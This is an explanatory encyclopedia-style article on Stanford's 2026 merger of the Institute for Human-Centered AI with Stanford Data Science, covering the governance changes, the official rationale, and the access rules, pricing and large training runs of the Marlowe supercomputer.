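# The 2026 merger of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI and Stanford Data Science

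## The two organisations before the merger

On 4 May 2026 Stanford University announced it was merging the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which opened in 2019, with Stanford Data Science (SDS), a university-wide initiative that began in 2018. The merged institute keeps the name Stanford HAI, and the computer scientist James Landay, one of HAI's founders, directs it, according to the university's Stanford Report article *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute*. Here, "HAI" on its own refers to the institute before the merger.

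### What a university-wide institute is

Stanford has seven schools, including engineering, medicine and law. Professors normally belong to a department within a school, and students take their degrees there. A university-wide institute is outside this structure. Stanford University's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982, last revised in 2007) treats such institutes as exceptions to the normal way of organising research. They must involve faculty from more than one school, have a tenured professor as director, and report to the vice provost and dean of research, who oversees research across the university. They cannot admit students or confer degrees, and they must cross-list any course they offer for credit with a department. They usually have no professorships of their own, though the provost can approve exceptions.

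An institute has little formal authority over its member professors, but it can offer them grants, fellows, staff, rooms and computing time. Most of what HAI and SDS did was provide these things.

The policy also says that institutes should not be assumed to be permanent. Each is reviewed periodically to determine whether the reasons for creating it still hold, and it continues only if the vice provost agrees. Otherwise the university can close it, rewrite its charter or turn it into a department. The policy does not list merging with another institute as an outcome, although a new charter comes close. Stanford University's *Research Administration* counts 18 of these independent units, including HAI. SDS had the lesser title of "initiative", but it was part of the same vice provost's office, so combining the two did not require taking anything from a school.

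### HAI

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had directed Stanford's AI laboratory, and John Etchemendy, a philosopher, trace the institute to a conversation in Li's driveway in the summer of 2016. Etchemendy was then provost, the university's chief academic officer. According to their account in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019), Li started the conversation with Etchemendy's efforts as provost to bring technology to the humanities. According to a later Stanford HAI history, the pair chose the term "human-centered" to bring every side of human life and society into the discussion of AI, and they offered faculty small seed grants while they were still planning the institute. The term "human-centered AI" now means AI that helps people rather than replacing them, and whose designers consider its effects on users, communities and society from the start.

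HAI opened on 18 March 2019 with a symposium at which Bill Gates and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, spoke. Stanford now names four founders: Li, Etchemendy, Landay and the computer scientist and linguist Chris Manning. At the launch, Li and Etchemendy were the directors, and Landay and Manning were two of the six associate directors. Adams, in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, described a mission to improve the human condition through AI research, education, policy and practice, and counted 200 participating faculty from all seven schools. HAI had already supported about 55 research teams, including one working on refugee resettlement and another on hospital intensive care. It planned to hire at least 20 new faculty jointly with schools and departments.

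The Institute for Human-Centered AI's research had three themes, which barely changed afterwards: how AI affects people and institutions, how AI tools can extend human abilities, and how to build new kinds of machine intelligence inspired by human intelligence.

Stanford HAI worked mainly through grants. Its *Annual Report 2022* (2023) put the number of faculty supported since the founding at 248. A five-year review in Stanford Report (2024) reported more than $40 million in support for over 300 scholars, and in November 2024 Landay cited more than 400 faculty in The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024). These are all the institute's own counts, and "scholars" may be a wider group than "faculty", so the growth is clearer than its exact rate. The grants ranged from seed grants for new collaborations to the larger Hoffman-Yee grants,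 funded by the philanthropists Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee, which went to six teams in 2022. HAI also gave out credits for commercial cloud computing. In the academic year 2021–22, 48 faculty shared $2.5 million in Google credits and seven shared $330,000 in Microsoft credits.

Besides providing funding, HAI supported scholars and ran its own programs. Its annual report for 2024–25 listed a cohort of 29 scholars, 12 interdisciplinary student teams, training for policymakers, and the AI Index, a yearly statistical report on the state of AI. Several research centers belonged to HAI or worked closely with it. Percy Liang's Center for Research on Foundation Models studies large AI models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, and it ran safety tests on 78 language models that year. Erik Brynjolfsson's Digital Economy Lab studies AI's effects on jobs and growth. HAI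 also absorbed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which dates from 1963, in the same year.

### Stanford Data Science

An earlier organisation, the Stanford Data Science Initiative, had the computer scientist Hector Garcia-Molina as its director, according to a seminar listing from Stanford Computer Science (2014). Companies paid for membership, and the initiative funded research that interested both them and the faculty. Between 2014 and 2017 it gave more than $5 million to more than 60 projects, according to the slides of its *2017 Annual Retreat* (2017).

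Stanford Data Science (SDS) dates its history from 2018. Its first director, the mathematician and statistician Emmanuel Candès, ran it for seven years, until the economist Guido Imbens succeeded him in April 2025. Candès told the university's trustees in 2020 that he wanted data science to be "horizontal", meaning that it should run through the whole university. SDS's programs followed from this aim. According to Stanford Report's *Guido W. Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science* (2025), SDS took in 30 doctoral students each year from all seven schools as Data Science Scholars. They kept working on problems in their own fields and learned methods from one another. A parallel program offered the same to postdoctoral researchers. One of these fellows had used satellite images to forecast landslides and was adapting the technique to monitor public health.

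Stanford Data Science's *Annual Update* lists five research centers at the end of 2024: causal science, open and reproducible science, sustainability, health, and the Center for Decoding the Universe, which opened that October as a joint venture with Stanford's institute for astrophysics. SDS has no departments of its own, so it shares its professors with other parts of the university. Over about 18 months, it recruited four junior faculty, each jointly with a department. Laura Gwilliams went to psychology and the neurosciences institute, Brian Hie to chemical engineering, Brian Trippe to statistics, and Ludwig Schmidt to computer science. All four teach in the undergraduate data science major, which is easily confused with SDS but belongs to the School of Humanities and Sciences.

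SDS was also the first to propose Marlowe, the university's shared research supercomputer. HAI's cloud credits had paid for time on machines owned by others, but SDS wanted a supercomputer on campus.

### Where data science and AI overlap

Data science is the work of drawing reliable conclusions from large amounts of data. AI researchers build systems that carry out tasks which otherwise take human intelligence. Machine learning, in which a program finds patterns in examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, belongs to both fields, so the border between them is hard to draw.

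Suppose a hospital wants to know from its records whether a drug saves lives. It has 1,000 patients, half of them severely ill, and its doctors gave the drug mostly to the severe cases. The numbers here are invented:

| | Died, with the drug | Died, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 120 of 400 (30%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All patients | 125 of 500 (25%) | 80 of 500 (16%) |

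The bottom row makes the drug look deadly. Yet in both groups the patients who took it died less often; the treated patients were simply sicker to begin with. The standard remedy is to compare like with like and then average over the whole population. Write Y for death (1 or 0), T for treatment and X for severity:

effect = Σₓ P(X = x) · (E[Y | T = 1, X = x] − E[Y | T = 0, X = x])

With these figures, the formula gives 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.40) + 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.075, or 7.5 fewer deaths per hundred patients. This is causal inference, the field in which Imbens shared a Nobel prize in 2021. Nobody can check the answer against the truth for any single patient, because no patient both took the drug and went without it. The estimate depends on the assumption that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. If doctors also favoured frail patients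 and nobody recorded frailty, the estimate will be wrong, and nothing in the calculation will show it.

If the hospital wants software that finds tumours in scans, engineers collect scans that radiologists have labelled and adjust the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. They then test it directly by counting its mistakes on labelled scans it has never processed. But a model that passes can still be useless for deciding on treatment, because spotting a tumour is a different problem from knowing what a drug would do to it.

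In practice the methods mix, because real records hold hundreds of variables instead of one and researchers often use machine learning to adjust for them. Data science projects also use images. A pathology study presented as a data science success in the 2017 retreat slides used tissue images and patient data to predict how patients would fare. HAI, in turn, gave one of its six large grants in 2022 to a team that wanted to match immigrants to the places where they would do best, a familiar kind of data science problem. Some people also worked on both sides. Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering and medicine, worked on the pathology study and was an associate director of HAI from its launch.

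Even the terms "data science" and "AI" were not used consistently. Stanford Report's *CoDa marks new era for computing and data science at Stanford* (2025) recalls a prediction by Candès that data analysis would lead to Nobel prizes, and notes that the 2024 prizes in physics and chemistry went to "data scientists". Two of those laureates, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, are among the best-known people in AI, and both were on HAI's first list of distinguished fellows. The 2017 slides, which date from 16 months before HAI opened, include fairness, privacy and the explanation of automated decisions under the challenge of making data science "human centric".

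David Studdert, the vice provost and dean of research, defended the merger by saying that the two fields share their mathematics and computing infrastructure. They do largely share these tools, but their questions differ more. In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring for AI's Next Era*, Landay attributed the human-centered perspective to HAI and the expertise in large-scale data to SDS. Shared tools are a good reason to share computers and technical staff, but a weaker reason to have one institute, since two organisations can share a machine or, as Stanford first planned, a building.

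### One building, then two addresses

The plan to house the two organisations together dates from HAI's launch in 2019, when Adams reported that HAI and "a new Data Science Institute" would anchor a 200,000-square-foot building intended as a gathering place for work across disciplines. Both institutes were part of the university's long-range plan, for which consultation began in 2017. HAI was the first initiative to come out of the plan.

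Architects started work in 2019. By December 2020, when the trustees approved the concept and the site, the project was called the Bridge Complex for the Digital Future. Stanford Report's *Stanford trustees express gratitude for campus pandemic response* listed its users as statistics, computer science, symbolic systems and related fields. The trustees discussed human-centered AI at the same meeting, but as a separate initiative. The planning application of March 2021, Stanford University's *Bridge Building ASA submission* (2021), describes a hub for data science. A fundraising page, Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Data Science & Computation Complex*, promises space to SDS, the social science program Stanford Impact Labs and three undergraduate programs. HAI is no longer among the building's users in any of the three sources, and none gives a reason.

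The result was the Computing and Data Science building, or CoDa, on the site of a former biology building. Its timing and the place of data science in it make it almost certainly the building planned in 2019, though no document confirms this. It was smaller than planned, at 167,000 square feet, and later than the trustees' target of autumn 2023. *Computing and Data Science building opens its doors* (The Stanford Daily, 2025) reported that faculty began to move in on 21 January 2025. A facilities director at the School of Engineering told the paper about the pandemic, late changes of vendor and supply shortages. SDS benefited from the move because it had until then borrowed rooms in Wallenberg Hall. It now shared a building with the departments of computer science and statistics, and the architects had mixed people from different departments on every floor. Candès expected the proximity to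 matter: "When you change physical space, you tend to change the way you think."

HAI, meanwhile, moved to the ground floor of the Gates Computer Science Building at 353 Jane Stanford Way during the academic year 2021–22, before construction of CoDa had finished. The dean of research's listing, Stanford University's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, still gives its address as Cordura Hall on Panama Street, presumably its earlier quarters. The planning application lists CoDa at 389 Jane Stanford Way. In early 2025, the two organisations therefore had separate directors and occupied separate buildings on the same street.

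## How the merger was decided and who runs the merged institute

Stanford announced the merger on 4 May 2026, but HAI had made the plan public some months earlier. No independent account of how the decision was made has come to light, so this history relies on Stanford's own statements. Stanford Report and HAI's website published the same announcement, credited to "Stanford Staff", alongside an interview in which the new leaders gave their reasons.

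### The steps towards one institute

On 17 February 2025, before HAI merged with SDS, HAI and the computer science department announced that the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL), which is much older than HAI, was now their joint laboratory. Carlos Guestrin, a machine learning researcher, succeeded Chris Manning as its director, according to Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025). Landay, then one of HAI's three co-directors, said it was increasingly clear that "AI and human-centered AI should not be separate fields."

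The Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) became a center within HAI, like Liang's Center for Research on Foundation Models, but kept setting its own research and education goals. In an interview for Stanford Report's *Carlos Guestrin to lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025), Guestrin called this "not a big change", because much of the lab's core faculty already worked with HAI or had received its funding. He hoped to draw on HAI's communications, events and fundraising. Through SAIL, HAI gained three members for its industry affiliate program, in which companies pay for membership and get research collaborations and access to faculty and events in return.

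Imbens took over from Candès at SDS on 1 April 2025. Stanford Report described this as a long-planned return to full-time research for Candès, who remained faculty lead for Marlowe. Imbens had been an associate director of SDS and led its causal science center for five years. He talked about growing the research community and taking its work into policy. Neither he nor Candès nor Studdert mentioned a merger.

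In the opening letter of HAI's annual report for 2024–25, HAI's three co-directors and executive director announced that it would join SDS "as a single institute" in the year ahead. They called this the most significant change to HAI's structure since its founding. Nobody from SDS signed the letter. The report's list of press coverage runs to 17 October 2025, so the report probably came out in late 2025 or early 2026. Stanford has not said whether it already had a merger in mind when it appointed Imbens.

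Leaders of HAI and SDS signed a joint submission to the White House on 26 December 2025, more than four months before the official announcement of the merger.

Imbens, Landay and Li led a transition team to prepare the merger. Imbens then returned to teaching and research early in 2026, after about a year in charge of SDS. Stanford has not described the team's work, so it is unclear whom the team consulted or whether it considered anything short of a full merger.

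Stanford has not said who made the final decision. It must at least have involved Studdert, the dean of research, because both organisations belonged to his office. According to Stanford University's *Research Offices*, the dean oversees the scope, direction, administration and resources of institutes outside the schools. Stanford also requires anyone proposing a new institute to submit a draft charter, a governance plan and a forecast of income and spending over three to five years, and to explain how the institute would affect the departments its professors come from. These rules may not cover a merger of two existing bodies. Such a proposal would answer most of the open questions, but none has come to light.

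### One director in place of three

Most of the leading figures in both organisations changed posts:

| | Before the merger | Since the merger |
|---|---|---|
| James Landay | Co-director of HAI | Director |
| Fei-Fei Li | Co-director of HAI | Co-chair of the advisory council; separately, Special Advisor on AI to Stanford's president |
| John Etchemendy | Co-director of HAI | Senior fellow and adviser |
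| John Hennessy | Former president of Stanford | Co-chair of the advisory council; special adviser to the institute |
| Guido Imbens | Director of SDS | Back to teaching and research |
| Emmanuel Candès | Faculty lead for Marlowe; director of SDS until March 2025 | Associate director for computational resources |
| Russell Wald | Executive director of HAI | Executive director |

Landay now runs the merged institute alone, after running Stanford HAI with Li and Etchemendy. He had moved up gradually from associate director. An older Stanford HAI page, *Leadership*, lists him as acting co-director while Li was on leave from her professorship. As director, he can set priorities for the institute's programs, grants and staff without needing two colleagues to agree. His authority is limited because the institute is still under the dean of research and its professors still belong to their departments.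 The amount he can spend without Studdert's approval is not public.

Landay's field is human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design systems for them. Stanford Report highlights two of his early projects. SILK, design software from the 1990s, "foreshadowed" today's tools Figma and Canva. UbiFit, which the university dates to the early 2000s, anticipated the Fitbit and the Apple Watch. Stanford does not claim that these later products built on his work. A better sign of his standing is the Lifetime Research Award he received in 2024 from SIGCHI, the human–computer interaction group of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society for computer scientists.

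His background also shows in what he asks of the institute's researchers. He wants them to consider an AI system's effects on users, communities and society from initial planning through development, deployment and maintenance. Designers in his field have traditionally focused on the individual user, and Landay told Stanford HAI that they need new methods and tools to design for communities and society.

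Hennessy told Stanford HAI that the advisory council would offer an outside perspective and help the institute "identify and secure the resources" it needs. Neither he nor the announcement mentions any power for the council to approve budgets, choose projects or remove the director.

Li's work for the president, Jonathan Levin, is separate from the council. It covers research, partnerships, education and student careers in all seven schools. She described it as helping Stanford to "think clearly and act strategically about AI", and as a way of connecting what different parts of the university are doing. This role is also advisory, and Stanford has not mentioned a budget or staff for it. Li, who also founded the AI company World Labs, no longer helps run the institute. But she now advises the president directly and co-chairs the council that advises Landay, who reports to the dean of research.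 Stanford has not explained what happens if Li and Landay disagree.

Candès's new post largely continues his earlier work for Marlowe. He cannot set the machine's rules alone, because the merged institute manages it with the dean of research's office and University IT, the university's central computing service. He is one of several associate directors and the only one with a stated area of responsibility. When Stanford HAI introduced three earlier associate directors, it described them as professors who serve for three years, help manage the institute's strategy, lead events and speak to journalists and policymakers.

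HAI's last annual report before the merger named six associate directors. Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* now lists 12 in its leadership section. At least three have close ties to SDS: Candès; Ramesh Johari, who co-directs the causal science center; and Risa Wechsler, whose astrophysics institute was SDS's partner in the Center for Decoding the Universe. Chiara Sabatti, a professor of statistics and biomedical data science, may be a fourth. The total is uncertain because Manning and two others are still titled associate director but are not in that section.

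The senior staff came from both organizations. Wald remains executive director, a job he took after serving as HAI's head of policy and then its deputy director. His nearest counterpart in data science was Chris Mentzel, whom Stanford University's *Chris Mentzel* lists as executive director of the university's new data science effort. Mentzel had earlier started an $80 million data science program at the Moore Foundation, a private funder of research. He is now managing director of research and campus engagement, according to Stanford HAI's *Chris Mentzel*.

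The merger looks more like HAI absorbing SDS than a merger of equals. HAI was much the larger partner and supplied the name, the director and the executive director. According to Stanford Report, it also brought its network of scholars, an extensive affiliate program and a record of $60 million in grants since its founding. SDS brought Marlowe and its fellowships for young researchers. People from SDS have a say in running the merged institute, but mostly one level below the top.

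The SDS name is still used for at least some purposes. Stanford HAI's *About* says that a center for computational market design joined "Stanford Data Science" in 2026. The doctoral fellowship continues under a combined name, and Stanford HAI's *News* says that the institute welcomed 15 new "HAI Data Science Scholars" on 1 October, almost certainly in 2026. Scholars hold their places for two years, so an intake of 15 a year would keep the program at 30 students, the number SDS used to host.

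### The official reasons

Levin, Studdert and Landay each gave a different reason for the merger. Levin emphasized coherence, telling Stanford Report that the merger creates a single community of scholars who together cover every aspect of AI, with the human-centered focus as their "north star". But HAI already had that focus and faculty from all seven schools, so for Levin's purposes SDS mainly added more people and more fields.

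Studdert pointed to the tools that the two fields share. He expects the merged institute to speed up research and open opportunities that neither organisation could have reached alone, though he did not name any.

Landay gave the fullest explanation, telling Stanford HAI that the founders had expected AI to matter a great deal but had not known how fast it would change life. He said this left much less time to shape AI for the public good. He thought that adding a few initiatives would not be enough, and that Stanford had to rethink how it organises its research. He also wants the institute to support teams of 20 to 30 people, much larger than a typical university laboratory.

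He also argued that researchers who want to improve health care, explain how the cosmos formed or make school systems work better now need large, often sensitive datasets and the ability to apply AI to them at scale. SDS could contribute a supercomputer and several research centers as well as its expertise in data. Stanford HAI's leaders had made a similar case in their annual report, saying they wanted to bring together the people who develop algorithms, build systems, study their effects and shape the rules for them.

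This is the best of the official reasons because it is specific about what each side was missing. A team that wants to train a model on hospital records needs statisticians who know what the records can prove, engineers who can train the model, and a large computer, but it can find them in two organisations as well as in one. Under HAI's arrangement with SAIL, for example, the laboratory got help with fundraising and events and kept its director and goals, while HAI got new corporate members. HAI also runs a health program with the medical school without having merged with it. Stanford could have offered SDS a similar arrangement, and none of its leaders has explained why that would not have been enough.

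A full merger lets Landay move grants, staff and fellowships between AI and data science without negotiating with another director, and it gives donors and companies one organisation to deal with instead of two. These practical advantages are probably a large part of what Stanford gains, although the leaders said little about them.

The argument from speed is harder to assess. The transition itself took time, keeping three senior professors busy for part of a year. When the interviewer asked Landay what success would look like, he said that Stanford would show how a research university can organise itself around a fast-changing technology. He gave no target for checking whether research had become faster.

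Saving money is another possible motive, since two organisations with similar programs may well have had duplicate administrative jobs. But the official accounts mention neither savings nor job cuts, and the announcement credits donors with much of what the two organisations had built. Without budgets from before and after the merger, this is a guess. There is no public record of opposition from SDS faculty, but Stanford would be unlikely to mention it in its own announcements.

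### "The front door for AI at Stanford"

Levin also called the merged institute "the front door for AI at Stanford". The institute has since adopted the phrase and, according to Stanford HAI, is now the front door for data science as well. The description is fairly accurate for outsiders, since a company or government that wants to know what Stanford does in AI will probably come to the institute first. The university's main page on the subject, *Human-Centered AI at Stanford*, takes its title from the institute. The figures at the top of the page are the number of faculty affiliated with the institute, the value of its grants and the number of GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) in Marlowe.

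Stanford's departments, not the merged institute, decide what students learn. In November 2026 the provost, Jenny Martinez, set aside $10 million to help departments redesign their majors for a time when AI can write essays and code. Each department can apply for up to $750,000, according to Stanford Report's *Stanford invests $10 million to rethink majors for the AI age* (2026), so the money would cover at least 13 departments. The undergraduate education office manages the grants with the teaching initiative AI Meets Education at Stanford and the Stanford Accelerator for Learning. The merged institute does not help manage them, even though transforming education is one of its three official aims. It may still have some influence, since Landay has said that it works closely with the Accelerator. For comparison, the institute's own Hoffman-Yee grants for 2026 total $3.5 million, shared by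 seven teams, according to Stanford HAI's *AI’s Future Is Still a Choice*.

The wider university also makes other decisions about AI on campus. The Faculty Senate, which represents the professors, took up disciplinary policy on AI in October (Schmidt, 2026, *Faculty Senate reviews AI disciplinary policy*). Six weeks later, Schmidt (2026) reported in *Stanford cements deals with AI tools, sparking criticism* that Stanford gives all its affiliates access to three AI tools and that some faculty are critical of the decision. University IT normally provides software for the whole campus. These tools and rules will affect most students and staff more from day to day than a research institute does.

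The medical school's AI programs differ in their ties to the institute. The school and the institute jointly run RAISE Health, a program on the responsible use of AI in medicine. The school also has a Center for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine and Imaging, whose researchers built models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays and CT scans. Stanford University's fundraising page for the institute, *A leap for humankind*, presents these models among the institute's successes. However, HAI's 2025 annual report lists RAISE Health among the institute's centers and labs but omits the imaging center.

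People with two jobs connect the institute to much of this work. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz leads the imaging center, is a senior fellow of the institute and works for the dean of research as a senior associate vice provost. Michele Elam, a professor of English and another senior fellow, holds a similar post in the undergraduate education office and co-leads the teaching initiative that helps manage the provost's $10 million. They can bring the institute's ideas into these offices, but Landay has no authority over the offices' decisions. Li holds the only new post that covers AI in all seven schools, and her role is purely advisory.

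## The Marlowe supercomputer and who gets to use it

The Marlowe supercomputer, named after the film noir detective Philip Marlowe, was SDS's largest contribution to the merger. It has 248 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, and professors in all seven schools can apply to use it. Stanford committed $30 million to the machine, which is housed at SLAC, a national laboratory that Stanford runs for the Department of Energy. Researchers began using Marlowe in October 2024, about 18 months before the university announced the merger.

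### The machine and its staff

Marlowe has 31 nodes, according to Stanford HAI's *About Marlowe*. Each node is a server with eight GPUs, two CPUs and 2 terabytes of memory. The nodes share 5.5 petabytes of storage, of which 2.5 petabytes are fast working space for running jobs and the rest holds project and home files.

The links between the GPUs matter as much as their number, because a large model does not fit on one chip. During training, the computer has to store every parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) together with the latest correction to it and some running averages that the training method needs. With common settings this takes about 16 bytes per parameter. For a model of 80 billion parameters, the size of the largest that anyone has tested on Marlowe, that gives:

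80 billion × 16 bytes = 1,280 gigabytes

One H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and a full node has 640, so this model needs at least two nodes even before it processes any data. A 32-billion-parameter model needs 512 gigabytes and would barely fit on one node, but training it there would take far too long, so engineers spread the work over many nodes. Each group of GPUs works on different examples, and after every step the groups must combine their corrections before continuing.

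For the 32-billion-parameter model, those corrections come to about 64 gigabytes per step. Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe* gives top speeds of 900 gigabytes a second between GPUs in the same node and 3.2 terabits (400 gigabytes) a second between a node and the rest of the machine. At the second speed, a node can send 64 gigabytes in about a sixth of a second, compared with 51 seconds over a 10-gigabit office network. Real exchanges take longer because the data has to make several trips, but the office network would still be far slower. In *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* (2026), a whole training step for smaller models took about 3.8 seconds, so GPUs on an office network would spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

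Two teams run Marlowe. Research data scientists, who now belong to the merged institute, help professors adapt their code to run on many GPUs and make it faster. Systems staff at Stanford Research Computing, part of University IT, install and operate the hardware. Candès sets the machine's scientific direction.

Stanford HAI lists five scientists and a program manager on Marlowe's research side, and four people on the systems side. It promises to partner every professor using Marlowe with a research data scientist. More than 200 groups have used the machine, or about 40 per scientist, although not all of them are active at once. One of the five scientists also directs the team and two have joint appointments elsewhere at Stanford, so most groups probably get occasional advice rather than a steady collaborator. NVIDIA provides some of the remaining support. In Stanford HAI's *Marlowe Computing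 Spotlight*, the neuroscience lab of Andreas Tolias thanks NVIDIA engineers based on campus for helping it train models on 128 GPUs.

### How a research group gets time

Only a faculty member can open an account. The principal investigator, the professor who leads a research group and is responsible for its grants, submits a short statement of the group's research area and the number of GPU-hours (one GPU used for one hour) it expects to use. Students and postdoctoral researchers work under the professor's account. Most new groups are running jobs within a week, according to Stanford HAI's *Apply for access to Marlowe*.

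Each new group gets 5,000 free GPU-hours, which it must use in its first full operating cycle of about 12 weeks. On a single node, they last about 26 days. Stanford HAI's *SLURM on Marlowe*, a guide to the job-scheduling software, restricts free hours to the "batch" queue, where no job can take more than 16 nodes (128 GPUs). A job that size would use up the free hours in 39 hours. Marlowe's biggest runs use 192 GPUs, so a new group can't use its free hours for them.

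There are three queues, with prices that took effect on 1 September 2026:

| Queue | Who uses it | Largest job | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preempt | Any approved group | Changes with demand | $0.25 |
| Batch | New groups with free hours; medium projects | 16 nodes for 2 days | Free for new groups, then $0.30 |
| Hero | Large projects | 31 nodes for 30 days | $0.30 |

Jobs in the preempt queue run on idle nodes. When a batch or hero job needs the node, the software stops the preempt job and later restarts it from the beginning, so researchers have to save their progress as they go. The queue works well for short experiments but poorly for training large models.

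A group that wants more than this applies for a project, which lasts one cycle. Medium projects get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and large projects get more. According to Stanford HAI's *Project application guide*, the group submits a two- to four-page statement on its computing needs, its experience with similar machines, and how well its code runs as the number of GPUs grows. The group must also explain why a laboratory's own computers, a commercial cloud or Sherlock, Stanford's older general-purpose cluster, would not be enough. Applicants for large projects need strong evidence that their code is ready.

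Staff judge these statements mainly on technical grounds. Under the guide, applicants for medium projects should concentrate on computing rather than give "a full scientific narrative", and describe expected results only briefly. This keeps applications short and stops badly prepared jobs from wasting time on the machine. It also favours groups that already know how to use GPUs, though the free hours give newcomers a chance to learn. The merged institute has a human-centered mission, and Landay wants researchers to consider effects on users and society from the first stage of planning, but the published criteria for using Marlowe, the institute's scarcest resource, don't include those effects.

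Marlowe was free until July 2025, and its prices have risen since then but are still low. Stanford Data Science's *Marlowe Recharge* lists a preempt price of $0.15 per GPU-hour until the end of 2025 and $0.20 from January 2026, so the current $0.25 is two-thirds more than the price a year ago. The dean of research's office sets the rates and keeps them below market value. A medium project that uses all its 10,000 hours costs $3,000, plus $20 a month for each terabyte of project storage. If every GPU ran all year at the highest rate, the charges would bring in about $650,000, a small amount compared with a $30 million commitment. The university is therefore paying for nearly all of the machine, and the charges probably discourage waste more than they recover costs.

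### How busy it is, and with whose work

Marlowe passed 3 million GPU-hours on 31 August 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates*. The count starts on 18 October 2024, 682 days earlier, and the most the machine could have delivered in that time is:

248 GPUs × 24 hours × 682 days ≈ 4.06 million GPU-hours

Marlowe therefore delivered about 74% of its capacity, equal to about 183 GPUs in use around the clock. That average is respectable, since it includes days lost to maintenance and three months of testing before the machine opened to all researchers in January 2025. Queues may still have been long in busy weeks. The figure also measures how long groups held the GPUs, which can be much longer than the time the GPUs spent on useful calculations.

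By 24 November 2026, more than 200 research groups had used Marlowe. The machine can deliver about 500,000 GPU-hours in a 12-week cycle. If 200 groups shared these equally, each would get 2,500, half of what a new group receives for free. The system works because only a few groups need a lot of GPU time at any one time.

Stanford has not published a breakdown of use by school or by group. The 15 professors in Stanford HAI's *Researcher profiles* give some idea of who the heavy users are. Eight are in engineering, five in medicine, and two in humanities and sciences: Candès and Dan Yamins, who works in psychology and computer science. None comes from law, business, education or sustainability. The profiles are only a selection, and Marlowe has users in other fields. Stanford HAI's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale* features Elizabeth Schumann, a music professor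 whose group is training a model for a screen-free device that encourages children to explore music. Still, access for all seven schools doesn't make Marlowe useful to all of them, since few legal scholars, for example, have a reason to train a model on 128 GPUs.

The projects combine data science and AI. Candès's group studies the statistical question of how to tell when an AI system's output can be trusted, and it used Marlowe for part of the work on s1, a low-cost reasoning model. Kay Giesecke's group in management science trains language models for finance on text in chronological order, because a model trained on text about the 2008 crash can't be used to test how well someone could have predicted it in 2007.

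### The hero runs

In a hero run, one team reserves most of Marlowe for a single large computation. Yamins's team was the first to do this. It builds "counterfactual world models", which learn from video to predict how a scene would change if something in it moved. Yamins, who studies both brains and AI, thinks people use similar internal models to plan and imagine.

On 7 February 2026 the team completed a 24-hour test of an 80-billion-parameter model on 24 nodes, or 192 GPUs. Stanford HAI's *Milestone* reports that the run reached 45% "model FLOPS utilization". This figure compares the arithmetic that the model strictly needs with the most that the chips could do in theory:

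utilization = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of GPUs × peak speed of one GPU)

Tokens are small pieces of a model's training data, such as parts of words or codes for patches of an image. The formula includes a 6 because training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. GPUs never reach 100% because they also wait for data, exchange corrections and do work that the formula leaves out. Meta reported 38% to 43% when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on far more GPUs, so 45% is a good result. It means that the team's code and Marlowe's links work well together. It doesn't measure the quality of the model, and no model of this size would be good after only one day of training.

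The same formula may explain why the team went on to train a smaller model. An H100 has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second for this type of arithmetic. At 45% of that speed, 192 of them could train the 80-billion-parameter model on about 15 billion tokens a day. A common rule of thumb for language models is 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.6 trillion tokens for this model. That would take more than 100 days, and the hero queue allows 30. A 32-billion-parameter model would need 640 billion tokens, which would take about 17 days. Video models may need a different ratio, and Stanford has not given its reason for the choice.

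The first full hero run was for PSI-32B, the 32-billion-parameter model. According to Stanford HAI's *First Hero Run Scheduled* (2026), the team reserved 24 nodes for 30 days from 27 May. The total, about 138,000 GPU-hours, equals the free hours that 27 new groups get. At the price then, it would have cost about $35,000, though Stanford has not said what the team paid. Stanford HAI's *Training Brain-Scale Neural Networks on Marlowe* puts the cost on a commercial cloud at "tens of thousands of dollars per run". If that refers to the one-day test, 30 days would have cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, more than most professors could pay from a normal grant.

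On 1 July, Stanford HAI's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2* (2026) announced that the run was complete and the model was "now in benchmark evaluation". Five months later, Stanford has published no results, so the run has shown that Marlowe can sustain a month-long job but has so far revealed little about the science. There is some reason for optimism, because *Physical Object Understanding with a Physically Controllable World Model* reports that PSI models kept improving as they grew from 100 million to 7 billion parameters, with no sign of levelling off. But PSI-32B is more than four times larger than the largest of those models, and better prediction of video does not guarantee better answers to questions about it.

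The lab has published results for another model in the same family, which is easy to confuse with PSI-32B. *Ψ-0.6* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that combines video prediction with language. The model can answer questions such as whether a moved table would hide a chair by first generating the scene with the table in its new place. It correctly predicted how a named object would move in 56.4% of test cases, compared with 50.8% for a chain of specialised programs. On questions about the results of such moves, it scored 73.1%, slightly below the 76.3% of a standard vision-language model trained on the same data.

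The paper thanks the Marlowe team for computing support, but the lab did the model's base training on Google's own AI chips (TPUs). That training took about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, which 192 of Marlowe's GPUs could have done in about 16 days by the formula above. Even the group with the best access to Marlowe therefore relied on a company's chips to train a model that Marlowe was large enough to handle.

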